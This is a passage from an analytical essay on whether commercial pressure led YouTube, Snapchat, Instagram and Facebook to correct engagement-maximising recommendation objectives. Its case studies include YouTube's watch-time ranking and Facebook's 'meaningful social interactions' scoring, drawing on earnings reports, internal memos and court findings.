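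It is unclear whether YouTube made this change to protect its revenue. Goodrow argued in 2021 that borderline videos lose money because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. When YouTube demoted tabloid content, he wrote, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with having no limits. This slow gain, which a two-week test could miss, suggests that demoting some bad content pays for itself. But Goodrow gave no such result for borderline videos. He said they made up well under 1% of what people watched through recommendations in 2021, so the missing ads were probably worth little to a company of YouTube's size.

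A bigger commercial threat was that advertisers would leave the whole site, as many did in March 2017. Goodrow also listed the concerns of the public, the press and policymakers among the reasons to act. The 2019 change came after years of scandal, and worry about regulation may have mattered as much as revenue. It therefore fits the claim about commercial self-correction less well than the 2012 change does.

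### Did watch time promote extreme content?

Critics argue that a recommender rewarded for watch time will lead people towards increasingly extreme videos because people watch those the longest. Recommendations drive about 70% of views on YouTube, according to Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, so even a slight tendency to do this could affect many people.

Much of the case that ranking by watch time led YouTube viewers to extreme videos rests on personal accounts, including several in *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*. In 2016, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies to check some quotations, and YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. In Brazil, a 16-year-old looking at guitar videos received a recommendation for a guitar teacher who also posted far-right tirades.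 These accounts show that the recommender could send someone from ordinary videos to extreme ones, but not how often it did or whether ranking by clicks would have done the same.

Some evidence also comes from inside the company. In early 2018, according to two people who spoke to Bloomberg, a YouTube employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. This was one employee's exercise, and the engagement could have come from devoted fans who would have searched for the videos anyway. YouTube's own 70% figure is stronger evidence that recommendations played a part, because borderline viewing from recommendations could fall by 70% only if recommendations had been supplying some of it.

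Goodrow disputed the charge, writing that YouTube had seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. People upload far more videos claiming that the Earth is flat than videos saying it is round, but the flat-Earth ones get far fewer views each. Most viewers said in surveys that they didn't want these videos recommended to them. But a minority could still watch them for hours without making the average high, and a personalised recommender would show them to that minority. Extremist material was on YouTube before the watch-time objective, and researchers were already studying jihadist videos there in 2008.

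Goodrow also cited independent papers that he said had found recommendations weren't steering viewers towards extremes. But a study of recommendations after 2019 tests a system that already demoted borderline videos. The same limit applies to *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), which used simulated users that first watched many videos on one topic and then tried to clear it from their recommendations. Neither step changed the suggestions beside the current video much, which counts against a simple spiral in which each video leads to more like it. However, the simulated users followed a script, and a real person may pick the most provocative suggestion every time.

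The same researchers surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and found that 44% didn't know about its "Not interested" button. Many people who dislike YouTube's recommendations therefore don't use the most direct way to tell the company.

A long-run holdout with a different objective could have shown whether watch time itself was to blame, and YouTube had the means to run one. The recommender appears to have spread borderline videos before 2019, but without such results, it is unknown how much the watch-time objective contributed.

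### What YouTube says it optimises now

On its help page for creators, YouTube says it aims to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction" and lists watch time as one signal among many. In September 2026, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at the company, similarly described the objective as long-term value to the user, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. He said YouTube judges this partly by whether people return. He also said it doesn't assume all watch time is valuable, since a viewer may sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. This is close to what a company with a long-term outlook should want, but Beaupré gave no figures, and his interviewer was a colleague.

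In The Daily's *'The Interview': What Is YouTube’s Dominance Doing to Us?* (2026), Lulu Garcia-Navarro asked YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, about an estimate that humanity spends 2% of its waking hours on YouTube, and whether the goal was 3%. Mohan replied that the company measures itself by viewer satisfaction. YouTube's executives still talk to investors about hours. According to PPC Land, Google's chief business officer told investors in October 2025 that recommendations were driving "robust watch time growth" in the areas that earn the most. In remarks that Alphabet, Google's parent company, published in May 2026, Mohan cited 200 million hours of viewing a day on American televisions.

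Creators also have a financial reason to care about watch time. To qualify for a share of advertising revenue, a channel needs a minimum number of watch hours on its long videos or a minimum number of views on its Shorts, the vertical clips of up to three minutes that compete with TikTok. In February 2027, YouTube will double the long-video threshold for new applicants to 8,000 hours a year.

### The return of the view

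On March 31, 2025, YouTube began counting a view whenever a Short starts to play or replay, with "no minimum watch time requirement". Someone who swipes past ten Shorts in five seconds now adds ten views to the public totals, up from none under the old rule.

According to Tubefilter (2025), YouTube made the change to show advertisers that its clips reached as many people as its rivals' did. Instagram already counted every play, and TikTok's totals usually ran higher than YouTube's for similar videos. Digiday reported that brands and agencies welcomed the change, while creators ranged from indifferent to sceptical. In August 2026 YouTube extended the rule to every format, so even a long video gains a view as soon as it starts playing under a resting cursor.

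YouTube loosened its view count for Shorts because rivals' looser counting had put it at a disadvantage in selling ads. It kept the old count under the name "engaged views", which still determines what creators earn from Shorts, and YouTube (2026) stated that the recommender had not changed. The looser count did not restore the objective that YouTube had dropped in 2012. Commercial pressure had the opposite effect that year, leading YouTube to adopt a measure that better reflected what people watched.

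The public view count can still influence what people make, because brands often price sponsorships by the thousand views. Creators told Mendez (2026, *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*) that they feared a flood of low-quality AI-generated videos. In October 2026, YouTube said it would stop recommending unoriginal Shorts (Romero, 2026, *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*).

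## Snapchat in 2018 and Instagram in 2022: changes that users rejected

YouTube saw its clickbait problem in its own data, without needing viewers to protest. Snapchat's users in 2018 and Instagram's in 2022 objected loudly to changes in the apps, and both companies reversed part of those changes. The two cases mainly test whether people who dislike a change use the app less and whether the company then undoes it, which are the later steps in the argument for self-correction. They are weaker evidence about harm, since most users were complaining that an app had become annoying.

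### Why Snap redesigned its app

Snapchat is an app for sending photos and short videos, called Snaps, that disappear after viewing. Users can also post Stories, sequences of Snaps that stay up for a day. In November 2017, Snap (2017) told investors that it had added 4.5 million daily users in the third quarter, fewer than it wanted. People had long complained that the app was hard to understand, so the company was redesigning it. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive, warned of "a strong likelihood" that the redesign would disrupt the business in the short term.

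Before the redesign, Snapchat put the newest Stories at the top. This favored people who posted often, many of them for a living, and their Stories pushed those of close friends down the list. The redesign moved professional creators and publishers to a separate section called Discover. It also ranked friends' Stories by how close the relationship was and merged them with the list of chats.

Spiegel told investors that Snap put such principles ahead of short-term growth, so the redesign was not simply an attempt to increase engagement. But Snap also expected to gain from the new layout, which gave it more room for the publishers' content that carried its ads.

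Snap had some warning before it released the redesign. It began testing the new design in early December 2017, and 9to5Mac reported that some measures of engagement rose but many others, including engagement with Stories, fell. Many employees also warned Spiegel about the likely effects. He delayed the release until the beginning of 2018, then went ahead.

### What the redesign cost

Within weeks, 1.2 million people had signed a petition against the redesign, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Daily users peaked in the first quarter of 2018, as the year-end results from Snap show:

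| Quarter | Daily users (millions) | Growth in users over a year | Revenue ($ millions) | Growth in revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2017 | 178 | 17% | 208 | 62% |
| Q4 2017 | 187 | 18% | 286 | 72% |
| Q1 2018 | 191 | 15% | 231 | 54% |
| Q2 2018 | 188 | 8% | 262 | 44% |
| Q3 2018 | 186 | 5% | 298 | 43% |
| Q4 2018 | 186 | 0% | 390 | 36% |

The fall of five million daily users from the peak looks small partly because a daily count doesn't capture people who open the app as usual but do less with it. On the October earnings call, an analyst pointed out that users were creating about 3 billion Snaps a day, down from 3.5 billion a year earlier. Spiegel replied that the number had been climbing before the redesign "and then fell with the redesign", which had hurt Snapchat's core business of communication (Snap (2018)). Snapchat had slightly more daily users than a year before,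 so the number of Snaps per user fell by roughly 18%.

Most of the daily users Snapchat lost had not quit. In August, Snap (2018) attributed the second-quarter fall in daily users mainly to people opening the app slightly less often, and said that the number who opened it at least once a month was still growing.

Spiegel told investors in May that the redesign had hurt revenue by disrupting users' behaviour and causing "apprehension" among advertisers. Snap's strategy chief, Imran Khan, said the damage was mostly to sponsored lenses and filters, the effects that users add to their own pictures (Snap (2018)). The average order for a lens was 37% smaller than a year earlier, but Snap was also switching its ad sales to an auction, which had already lowered its prices before the redesign.

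Snap's shares fell 15% after its disappointing May results (Segarra, 2018, *Snap Stock Plunges 15% On Disappointing Earnings*). By late October, they had lost more than half their value since the company's stock market debut in March 2017, and they fell as much as another 12% when Snap forecast a further loss of users (BloombergQuint, *Snapchat Lost Users in Quarter, Says Declines Will Continue*).

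If Snap had kept adding 4.5 million daily users a quarter, the pace that had disappointed it in 2017, it would have had about 205 million by the end of 2018, 19 million more than it did. At the fourth quarter's average revenue of $2.09 per user, those additional users would have brought in about $40 million, a tenth of that quarter's revenue. This rough estimate overstates the revenue lost to the redesign because it counts the whole shortfall as the redesign's effect.

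### What Snap reversed and what it kept

In May 2018, Snap was already rolling out what the Los Angeles Times called a redesign of the redesign. The new version put chats back in chronological order, which addressed one of the main complaints, and moved friends' Stories from the chat list to the right-hand side of the app. It still separated friends from publishers and ranked friends' Stories by closeness.

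Spiegel apologised to employees that autumn for rushing the redesign. According to Engadget's *Snap CEO Evan Spiegel admits app redesign was 'rushed'* (2018), he regretted not testing it more but did not regret separating friends from influencers. Snap reversed the parts of the redesign that got in the way of messaging but kept the separation, and by February 2019 Spiegel was telling investors that it had paid off. Snap reported that 30% more people were watching publishers' Stories and shows each day than a year earlier, and that advertising revenue from premium content had more than doubled.

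### How much of the loss came from the redesign?

Snapchat had a strong rival before its 2018 changes. Instagram copied Stories in 2016, and by February 2017 Snapchat's growth had slowed by 82%, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Firstpost (2018). But Snapchat's daily users were still growing by 18% a year at the end of 2017 and had stopped growing a year later. Competition from Instagram doesn't easily explain that timing, because it was present throughout. More likely, Instagram made it easier for users to leave. By October 2018, a survey by the research firm Piper Jaffray found Instagram ahead of Snapchat among teenagers (MarTech's *Snap Inc. Q3 revenue reached new heights, but users keep leaving* (2018)).

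Comparing Android and iPhone users does not cleanly separate the effect of Snapchat's new layout from that of bad software. The third-quarter decline was mainly among people with Android phones, where Snapchat had long been slow and unreliable. On iPhones, which also had the redesign, daily users were higher at the end of 2018 than a year before. That seems to point to the software as the cause, but Snap said that the redesign had itself made the Android app slower, and in October it was still planning to bring some of its iPhone improvements to Android. Android users therefore had both the slower app and the less polished layout.

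Daily users recovered to 190 million in the first quarter of 2019, when Snap (2019) finished releasing a rebuilt Android app. The company had kept friends and publishers separate, so users apparently tolerated that change. The redesign did do damage, as Spiegel admitted, but Snap published no experiment that separated the effects of the new ranking, the confusing layout and the slow software.

### Instagram's full-screen test

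In July 2022, Instagram was testing a feed that filled the screen with one photo or video at a time, much like TikTok's. It was also showing everyone more recommended posts from accounts they didn't follow. On July 25, Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian, two of the most-followed people on the app, shared a meme asking the company to "Make Instagram Instagram again". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the changes in a video, saying that more and more of Instagram would become video (9to5Mac (2022)).

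Three days after the meme, Mosseri backed down in an interview with the journalist Casey Newton, published in Platformer as *Instagram walks back its changes*. He said Instagram would withdraw the full-screen version within two weeks and temporarily show fewer recommended posts, but he would not say how many fewer.

Mosseri separated the complaints according to what people were doing in the app:

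- People disliked the full-screen design, and "the usage data isn't great", he said. Instagram withdrew it.
- People also complained about the amount of video, but they were sharing and watching more of it each year, and had been since before Instagram began pushing recommendations. Instagram kept going.
- Recommended posts fell in between. Mosseri thought too few of them were good enough to delight anyone, so Instagram cut them back while it improved the ranking.

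Newton reminded Mosseri that Facebook's users had objected fiercely to the News Feed when it was introduced, and that the company had kept it because people were spending more time on the site. Mosseri agreed that video on Instagram was a similar case. So the protest alone probably didn't determine what Instagram did. It gave way completely only where usage data supported the complaints.

Mosseri published no usage figures, so outsiders can't tell how badly the design performed. The test also caused no visible commercial loss, since only a small percentage of users were in it. Meta reported its first fall in quarterly revenue that week, but Newton pointed to other pressures, including Apple's privacy changes and competition from TikTok. If poor test results persuaded Instagram to stop, it avoided a loss like the one Snap suffered after releasing its redesign despite similar warnings.

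### The return of recommended posts

The day before Instagram's retreat became public, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that recommendations made up about 15% of what people saw in Facebook's feed, and more on Instagram. He expected the share to reach about 30% by the end of 2023. On the day of the retreat, Meta announced that a new recommendation model had raised watch time in Facebook's player for Reels, its short videos, by 15% (Social Media Today (2022)). Mosseri told Newton he was "confident" that recommendations on Instagram would grow again once they improved.

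On an earnings call in April 2024, Zuckerberg said that recommendations supplied about 30% of the posts in Facebook's feed and, for the first time, more than half of what people saw on Instagram. In November 2025, a federal judge, James Boasberg, found that Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends (SpaceDaily). The other 93% on Instagram includes posts from celebrities, shops and publishers that people follow, as well as recommendations. Some of the decline in viewing friends' content is also unrelated to ranking. Mosseri said in 2022 that friends had largely stopped posting to the feed and were sending each other photos in Stories and private messages instead.

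In its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) said that better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads by 10%. It also said that time spent watching video on Instagram had grown by more than 30% in a year, and that Reels was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $50 billion a year. Meta did not explain on the call how it had separated the effect of recommendations from other causes of growth. But its advertising revenue that quarter rose 26% from a year earlier, so if the return of recommended posts drove people away, the loss was too small to stop the business from growing quickly.

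### Discipline or delay?

"Discipline" fairly describes what happened with Instagram's full-screen feed. The company didn't like how people who tried the feed used the app, and it withdrew the design before most users had seen it. Snapchat also put users' chats back in chronological order, but only after a bad quarter.

Users only delayed the increase in recommended posts. Less than two years after Mosseri cut them back, their share of Facebook's feed had doubled and they made up most of Instagram's. A defender of markets could argue that the delay was the correction, because the recommendations weren't good enough, the protest and the data forced Meta to improve them, and people then chose to watch more. There is probably some truth in this, since someone who likes pottery is better off with good pottery videos than with bad ones.

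But the main evidence that recommendations improved is that people spent more time on them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions also lengthen when content merely becomes harder to stop watching. The change may also have succeeded because it was gradual. Mosseri compared a redesign to finding that someone has rearranged your desk, but users are unlikely to notice a rise in recommended posts from 20% of the feed to 21%.

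Boasberg took a more favourable view of the shift when he ruled on a claim by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, that Meta held an illegal monopoly. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* explains that he saw the move towards strangers' videos as a response to consumer preferences rather than a decline in quality. He gave little weight to surveys in which people were unhappy with Meta's apps, because he thought media coverage had shaped the answers. What people watch is reasonable evidence in a competition case, but it isn't enough to show whether engagement serves users well.

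The ruling is more useful on where unhappy users could go. The U.S. District Court's *Memorandum Opinion* records the FTC's argument that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Boasberg disagreed, partly because people switched to TikTok and YouTube when Meta's apps were unavailable (Weil (2025)). So Instagram's users had alternatives, and Mosseri feared in 2022 that they would switch to them if Instagram's video was worse.

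But Boasberg also found, in a passage that Tech Policy Press quoted, that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had developed "nearly identical main features". A Snapchat user who missed the old Stories in 2018 could find a close copy on Instagram. Someone who left Instagram in 2022 because it showed too many strangers' videos would have found even more of them on TikTok. Competition therefore gave Meta a strong reason to improve the videos it recommended, but much less reason to cut back on them.

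## Facebook's meaningful social interactions metric

On January 11, 2018, four years before Instagram began filling its feed with strangers' videos, Facebook announced that its News Feed would give priority to posts from friends, family and groups. The feed's new main objective was "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a score for comments, reactions and reshares. The change improved most of the numbers that Facebook's managers watched, but employees soon warned that it was also rewarding angry and misleading posts. The pressure to reverse it came mostly from staff memos, rather than from bad quarterly results like those that pushed Snap to retreat.

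### Two reasons for the change

Zuckerberg publicly gave well-being as the reason for the change. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people than interacting with friends. He changed the goal he gave product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact. He presented this as a sacrifice, predicting that people would spend less time on Facebook, though he also expected it to help the business in the long run.

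*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, describes memos and training videos in which employees discussed a second reason, the fear that people would eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and original posts, such as a photo of a new baby, had been declining for years. In one training video, an employee said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn its users into zombies. The employee then gave a commercial reason, much the same as the one given by people who argue that markets correct bad objectives: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

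A Facebook data scientist, writing in 2020 about the fall in engagement, said teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that professional videos were crowding out posts by ordinary people. In a May 2018 presentation that Cameron and colleagues published, another employee blamed ranking itself. The employee argued that a ranked feed hides the posts of boring acquaintances, so people have no reason not to add them as friends, and friendship on Facebook comes to mean little more than "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". People then share fewer personal things. Some colleagues disagreed, and the employee acknowledged that people used Facebook less as soon as the company switched ranking off.

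### How the points worked

Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports for CNN that they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts the authors would go on to write. For the first half of 2018, they settled on these values:

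- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for a reaction emoji, or for a reshare without added text
- 30 points for a "significant" comment, message or reshare

An RSVP to an event was worth 15 points according to Metz, but 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 if they were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

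These rules did not distinguish a five-word insult from a five-word condolence. They also did not fully match the survey results. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but a reshare with a few words added was worth 30 times as much as a like.

Take two invented posts, each shown to a thousand people:

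| Response | Points each | Photo of a garden | Points | Post calling a party's voters traitors | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 100 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 15 | 450 |
| Significant reshare | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 120 |
| **Total** | | 47 responses | **125** | 54 responses | **705** |

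The posts draw almost the same number of responses, but the divisive one scores more than five times as much. The multipliers narrow the gap, but the divisive post still scores 212 to the garden photo's 125 even if strangers supply all of its responses and friends, whose responses count in full, supply all of the photo's. A feed that ranks posts by predicted MSI will put the divisive post first.

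Facebook also counted what it called "downstream MSI". When deciding whether to show someone a post, the software estimated how likely people were to comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. The garden photo gets no reshares, so it gains no points this way. The divisive post gets nine. If the software predicted that each would add 20 points after the multipliers, the post would gain 180 points, nearly as many as the 212 it earned directly. Downstream MSI therefore rewarded posts for reaching people who had no connection with the author, which seems at odds with the aim of strengthening ties between friends.

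### What Facebook gained

On January 31, 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that changes to the feed had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, put the cut at roughly 5%. The drop occurred in the last quarter of 2017, so it reflects earlier steps, such as showing fewer viral videos, rather than the meaningful social interactions (MSI) ranking announced in January.

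Facebook's revenue for the same quarter was $12.97 billion, up 47% from a year earlier. Its shares dipped on the news about time spent, then rose 1.3% in after-hours trading once executives said advertising revenue wouldn't suffer. Daily users in the United States and Canada fell for the first time, from 185 million to 184 million, but worldwide they were still growing by 14% a year. Facebook had chosen the new objective in November 2017 in response to a fall in comments and posts. Like YouTube in 2012, it acted before it had lost many users.

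Investors reacted much more harshly on July 26, 2018, when Facebook's shares fell by 19%, wiping out about $119 billion of market value in a day. This is weak evidence that they penalized Facebook for MSI, because the company had just warned that its revenue growth, still 42%, would slow sharply in the second half of the year. It attributed the slowdown to exchange rates, a push towards Stories, and new privacy choices for users. Investors were punishing slower growth, and nothing suggests that they were concerned about divisive posts.

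Facebook's internal results were mostly good. Tests in August 2018 found that MSI had slowed the fall in comments and, in most cases, increased the number of people using Facebook each day. A research note from November 2019 described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue. The two sets of documents differ on time spent, which fell according to Hagey and Horwitz but rose according to Metz. Both could be right, because Metz refers only to time spent on the News Feed, and people may have spent less time watching videos elsewhere on Facebook.

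India was an exception. In April 2018, three months after the launch, Facebook found that its reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily users of its Android app there. Its researchers concluded that it could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more videos. By the end of September, Facebook was using a "more balanced strategy" of MSI plus video in 11 countries. As the claim about markets predicts, the company noticed a commercial loss, traced it to the objective and changed the objective, within about eight months of the launch. But the change was a response to falling use of the app, and it gave people more of the passive video that Zuckerberg had called bad for well-being.

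### Complaints from publishers, parties and users

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking was rewarding the most divisive things publishers made. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and no share included text, those responses were worth 545,000 points before the multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes. BuzzFeed's animal videos and self-care articles struggled to reach anyone, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

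Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed depended on traffic from social media. But Facebook's researchers found some support for his complaint. In November 2018 one of them reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, as did links to many of 13 other popular sites. This is a correlation, and a provocative headline could produce both the clicks and the angry comments. The researcher still drew a commercial lesson, comparing the feed to fast food, whose customers eventually learn that it is bad for them.

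Many publishers lost traffic. According to the data firm Comscore, visits fell 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018. Topix, which ran local forums and depended heavily on Facebook, lost 53%. Facebook had said in advance that publishers would lose out, so these losses were partly intended. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the change convinced them they couldn't rely on Facebook, but publishers had little power to hurt the company by leaving.

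Political parties adapted to the change in ranking. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what European parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. One said that they try to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

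Politicians have a motive to blame software for their own nastiness, and Facebook's researchers did not publish a count of posts to check the Polish estimate against. Outside figures are also hard to interpret. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, but the clashes would have raised tempers without Facebook. The parties' account is believable mainly because admitting to attacks is against their interest and because the account fits the metric's point system. A party that replaces a policy announcement with an attack gets more comments, and each comment counts as much as 30 likes.

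Facebook cared less about these complaints than about a fall in daily users because the complainers kept using the platform. A party can't leave the feed to its opponents, even if it finds the feed poisonous. As in the model of clickbait by Immorlica and colleagues, each competitor has to use the tactic because the others will.

Ordinary users were also unhappy. In repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many said that the quality of their feeds had declined, while the company's tests showed daily use improving. A Meta study cited by the U.S. District Court in the FTC's monopoly case may explain this. It found no significant and consistent effect of users' feelings about the company on how often they posted, commented or liked things, or on advertising revenue. The Federal Trade Commission (2025) argued that employees had linked worsening opinion to real changes in the product, and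 that people kept using it because they had nowhere else to go. Even if Judge Boasberg was right to attribute the worsening opinion to press coverage, Facebook could displease its users for a long time before it suffered financially.

### What outside researchers found

Researchers outside Facebook have had to work without records of what people saw in their feeds. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, asked 1,115 Americans which public pages and groups they followed, then collected 193 million posts published between 2012 and 2023 from a sample of those pages and groups. They trained a statistical model on the period before each ranking change, used it to forecast what would have happened without the change, and treated the difference between the forecast and the outcome as the change's effect.

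By this method, the 2018 change raised the political share of posts by 15.5% in the first year and 22.1% by the fourth. These are relative increases, so a share of 18% would become about 21% in the first year. The number of political posts barely moved, so the share rose because there were fewer posts about everything else. I estimate that those other posts fell by roughly 16% in the first year.

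Zaman and colleagues suggest that Facebook's ranking filtered out non-political posts, while political ones survived because people argue about them. Their data can't show this directly, because a ranking change alters which posts people see, and they counted the posts that pages published. More likely, pages about recipes or pets published less once their posts stopped reaching people. The later estimates also cover the pandemic and the 2020 election, and Zaman and colleagues describe their results as better evidence of the effect's direction than of its exact size.

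*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) used Facebook's counts of how often Americans viewed, clicked and shared links to 1,231 news sites. Engagement fell until the end of 2017, rose until early 2020 and then dropped abruptly. The two turning points coincide with the 2018 change and another ranking change in about March 2020. The rise in engagement can be compatible with the large loss of publisher traffic caused by the 2018 change, because the Comscore figures cover only a handful of sites over six months, and people can view and comment on an article on Facebook without visiting the publisher's site.

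The gap between the news that liberals and conservatives clicked on had been narrowing, but it widened around both turning points, and the quality of the news people clicked on declined. The sharper shift came in 2020, when conservatives turned to more extreme outlets. Fraxanet and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of ranking from that of outside events, and there were many such events in the spring of 2020. Links to other kinds of site followed a similar pattern, so whatever caused the shifts affected more than news.

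*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found a dramatic rise in engagement with local Republican parties' pages after the 2018 change, even though local Democratic parties posted more often. Yet in June 2018, Republicans including Donald Trump's digital strategist Brad Parscale met Facebook executives to complain about how the changes affected them.

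Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, responded to the Journal's reporting by saying that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is surely true, but the company's researchers had claimed only that MSI gave publishers and parties a reason to be nastier than they would otherwise be. The outside studies are consistent with that claim but don't prove it.

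### Which fixes Facebook accepted

Facebook employees proposed many changes. In April 2019, a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Others later focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing its role for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false information, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020, about a year and a half after Peretti's email.

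Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. After presenting the idea to Zuckerberg, she wrote in April 2020 that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was therefore judging the proposal by the faulty metric it was meant to fix. If the proposal worked, MSI would almost certainly fall, because Facebook would stop rewarding some of the comments and reshares that MSI counted.

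Protecting MSI may no longer have been good for business by then. In early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to the app, and that ranking public content better would do more. A company that cared only about money might have welcomed a reason to rely less on the metric. Zuckerberg may have had evidence that MSI still predicted something valuable, or Facebook may have kept the metric after the reason for adopting it no longer applied.

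Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in a change planned for October 2020, to zero. Staff settled on zero at the end of July, when many large advertisers were boycotting Facebook. They had consulted the communications department about whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", so public criticism probably played a part. The cut would make only a small difference to posts that get most of their points from comments, such as the traitors post in the example above. If all 20 of its reactions were angry, it would lose 100 points and keep 605. Even at the strangers' rate, it would score about 182, well ahead of the garden post. Facebook continued to reward comments, though it planned to stop counting deleted and single-character ones.

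Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times in November 2020 on another test, in which Facebook surveyed users about whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Facebook trained a model to predict the answers and demoted the posts it expected people to call bad. People then saw fewer of these posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team next tried a weaker demotion that applied to more posts. This left more of the bad posts in people's feeds, but the number of visits no longer fell, and Facebook adopted it.

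Facebook therefore had a measure of harm, a tool that reduced it and an estimate of how many visits it would lose by using the tool, and it chose the version that lost none. Visits do not capture this harm well, though a defender of the company could argue that they are a reasonable sign of value to users. The users had themselves judged the posts to be bad for the world, and much of the damage they had in mind would fall on other people. Someone who makes that judgment about a post may still open the app to read it.

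Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested several versions of MSI before launch and had kept refining it. Both statements are accurate but incomplete. The integrity team found the problems, but it could fix them on its own only when the fix would reduce engagement slightly. Other fixes needed approval from people whose main concern was engagement.

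### The sharing experiment

One of the original aims in 2018 was to get people to write more posts of their own. Facebook later found a way to do this in an experiment, described in a 2021 presentation that the public mostly could not see. At the FTC's trial against Meta in May 2025, the agency's lawyer, Daniel Matheson, questioned Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, about the experiment. Feiner reports in *FTC v. Meta* that people in it shared more original posts, but they spent less time on the app, opened it fewer times a day, and had a lower MSI score.

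Matheson gave a commercial explanation, that people who see all their friends' posts and don't come back see fewer ads. Alison suggested that friends' posts had displaced things people cared about more, such as posts from a support group. The fall in MSI gives Alison's explanation some support, because it suggests that people were interacting less as well as scrolling less. But that support depends on MSI measuring what people care about, which was the point in dispute.

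Other results from the same period suggest that MSI conflicted with original posting. According to the FTC, an internal presentation listed friends' original posts as the "main lever" for getting people to post, while showing more of friends' reshares increased MSI. A team with MSI as its target would therefore do better by promoting reshares than by promoting the personal posts that the 2018 change was supposed to revive. Facebook's researchers had found that reshares contained far too much misinformation and abuse.

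Users said they wanted more from their friends, and three of their four biggest complaints in a 2021 survey concerned friends' posts. Alison testified that people who got more such posts visited Facebook less. In another test, Facebook showed some users 20% more friends' content and others 20% less, and time spent hardly changed in either group. Boasberg concluded that people's actions contradicted their survey answers, and that friends' posts were scarce mainly because friends had stopped writing them. He may well be right about what brings people to the app. But a person can look at her sister's holiday photos for a minute and close Facebook satisfied, and that visit would appear as a loss on every metric in the experiment.

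### Politics and news since 2021

Facebook eventually reduced the weight of comments and shares for political posts. On February 10, 2021, a month after rioters attacked the US Capitol, it announced that it would test showing people less political content. In August, it expanded tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, a change close to what Stepanov had proposed 16 months earlier. Backstrom said that the disadvantages of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects such as politics had come to outweigh the benefits. User surveys and severe criticism of Facebook's role in the events before the riot had both encouraged the change, so it was not purely a response to the market.

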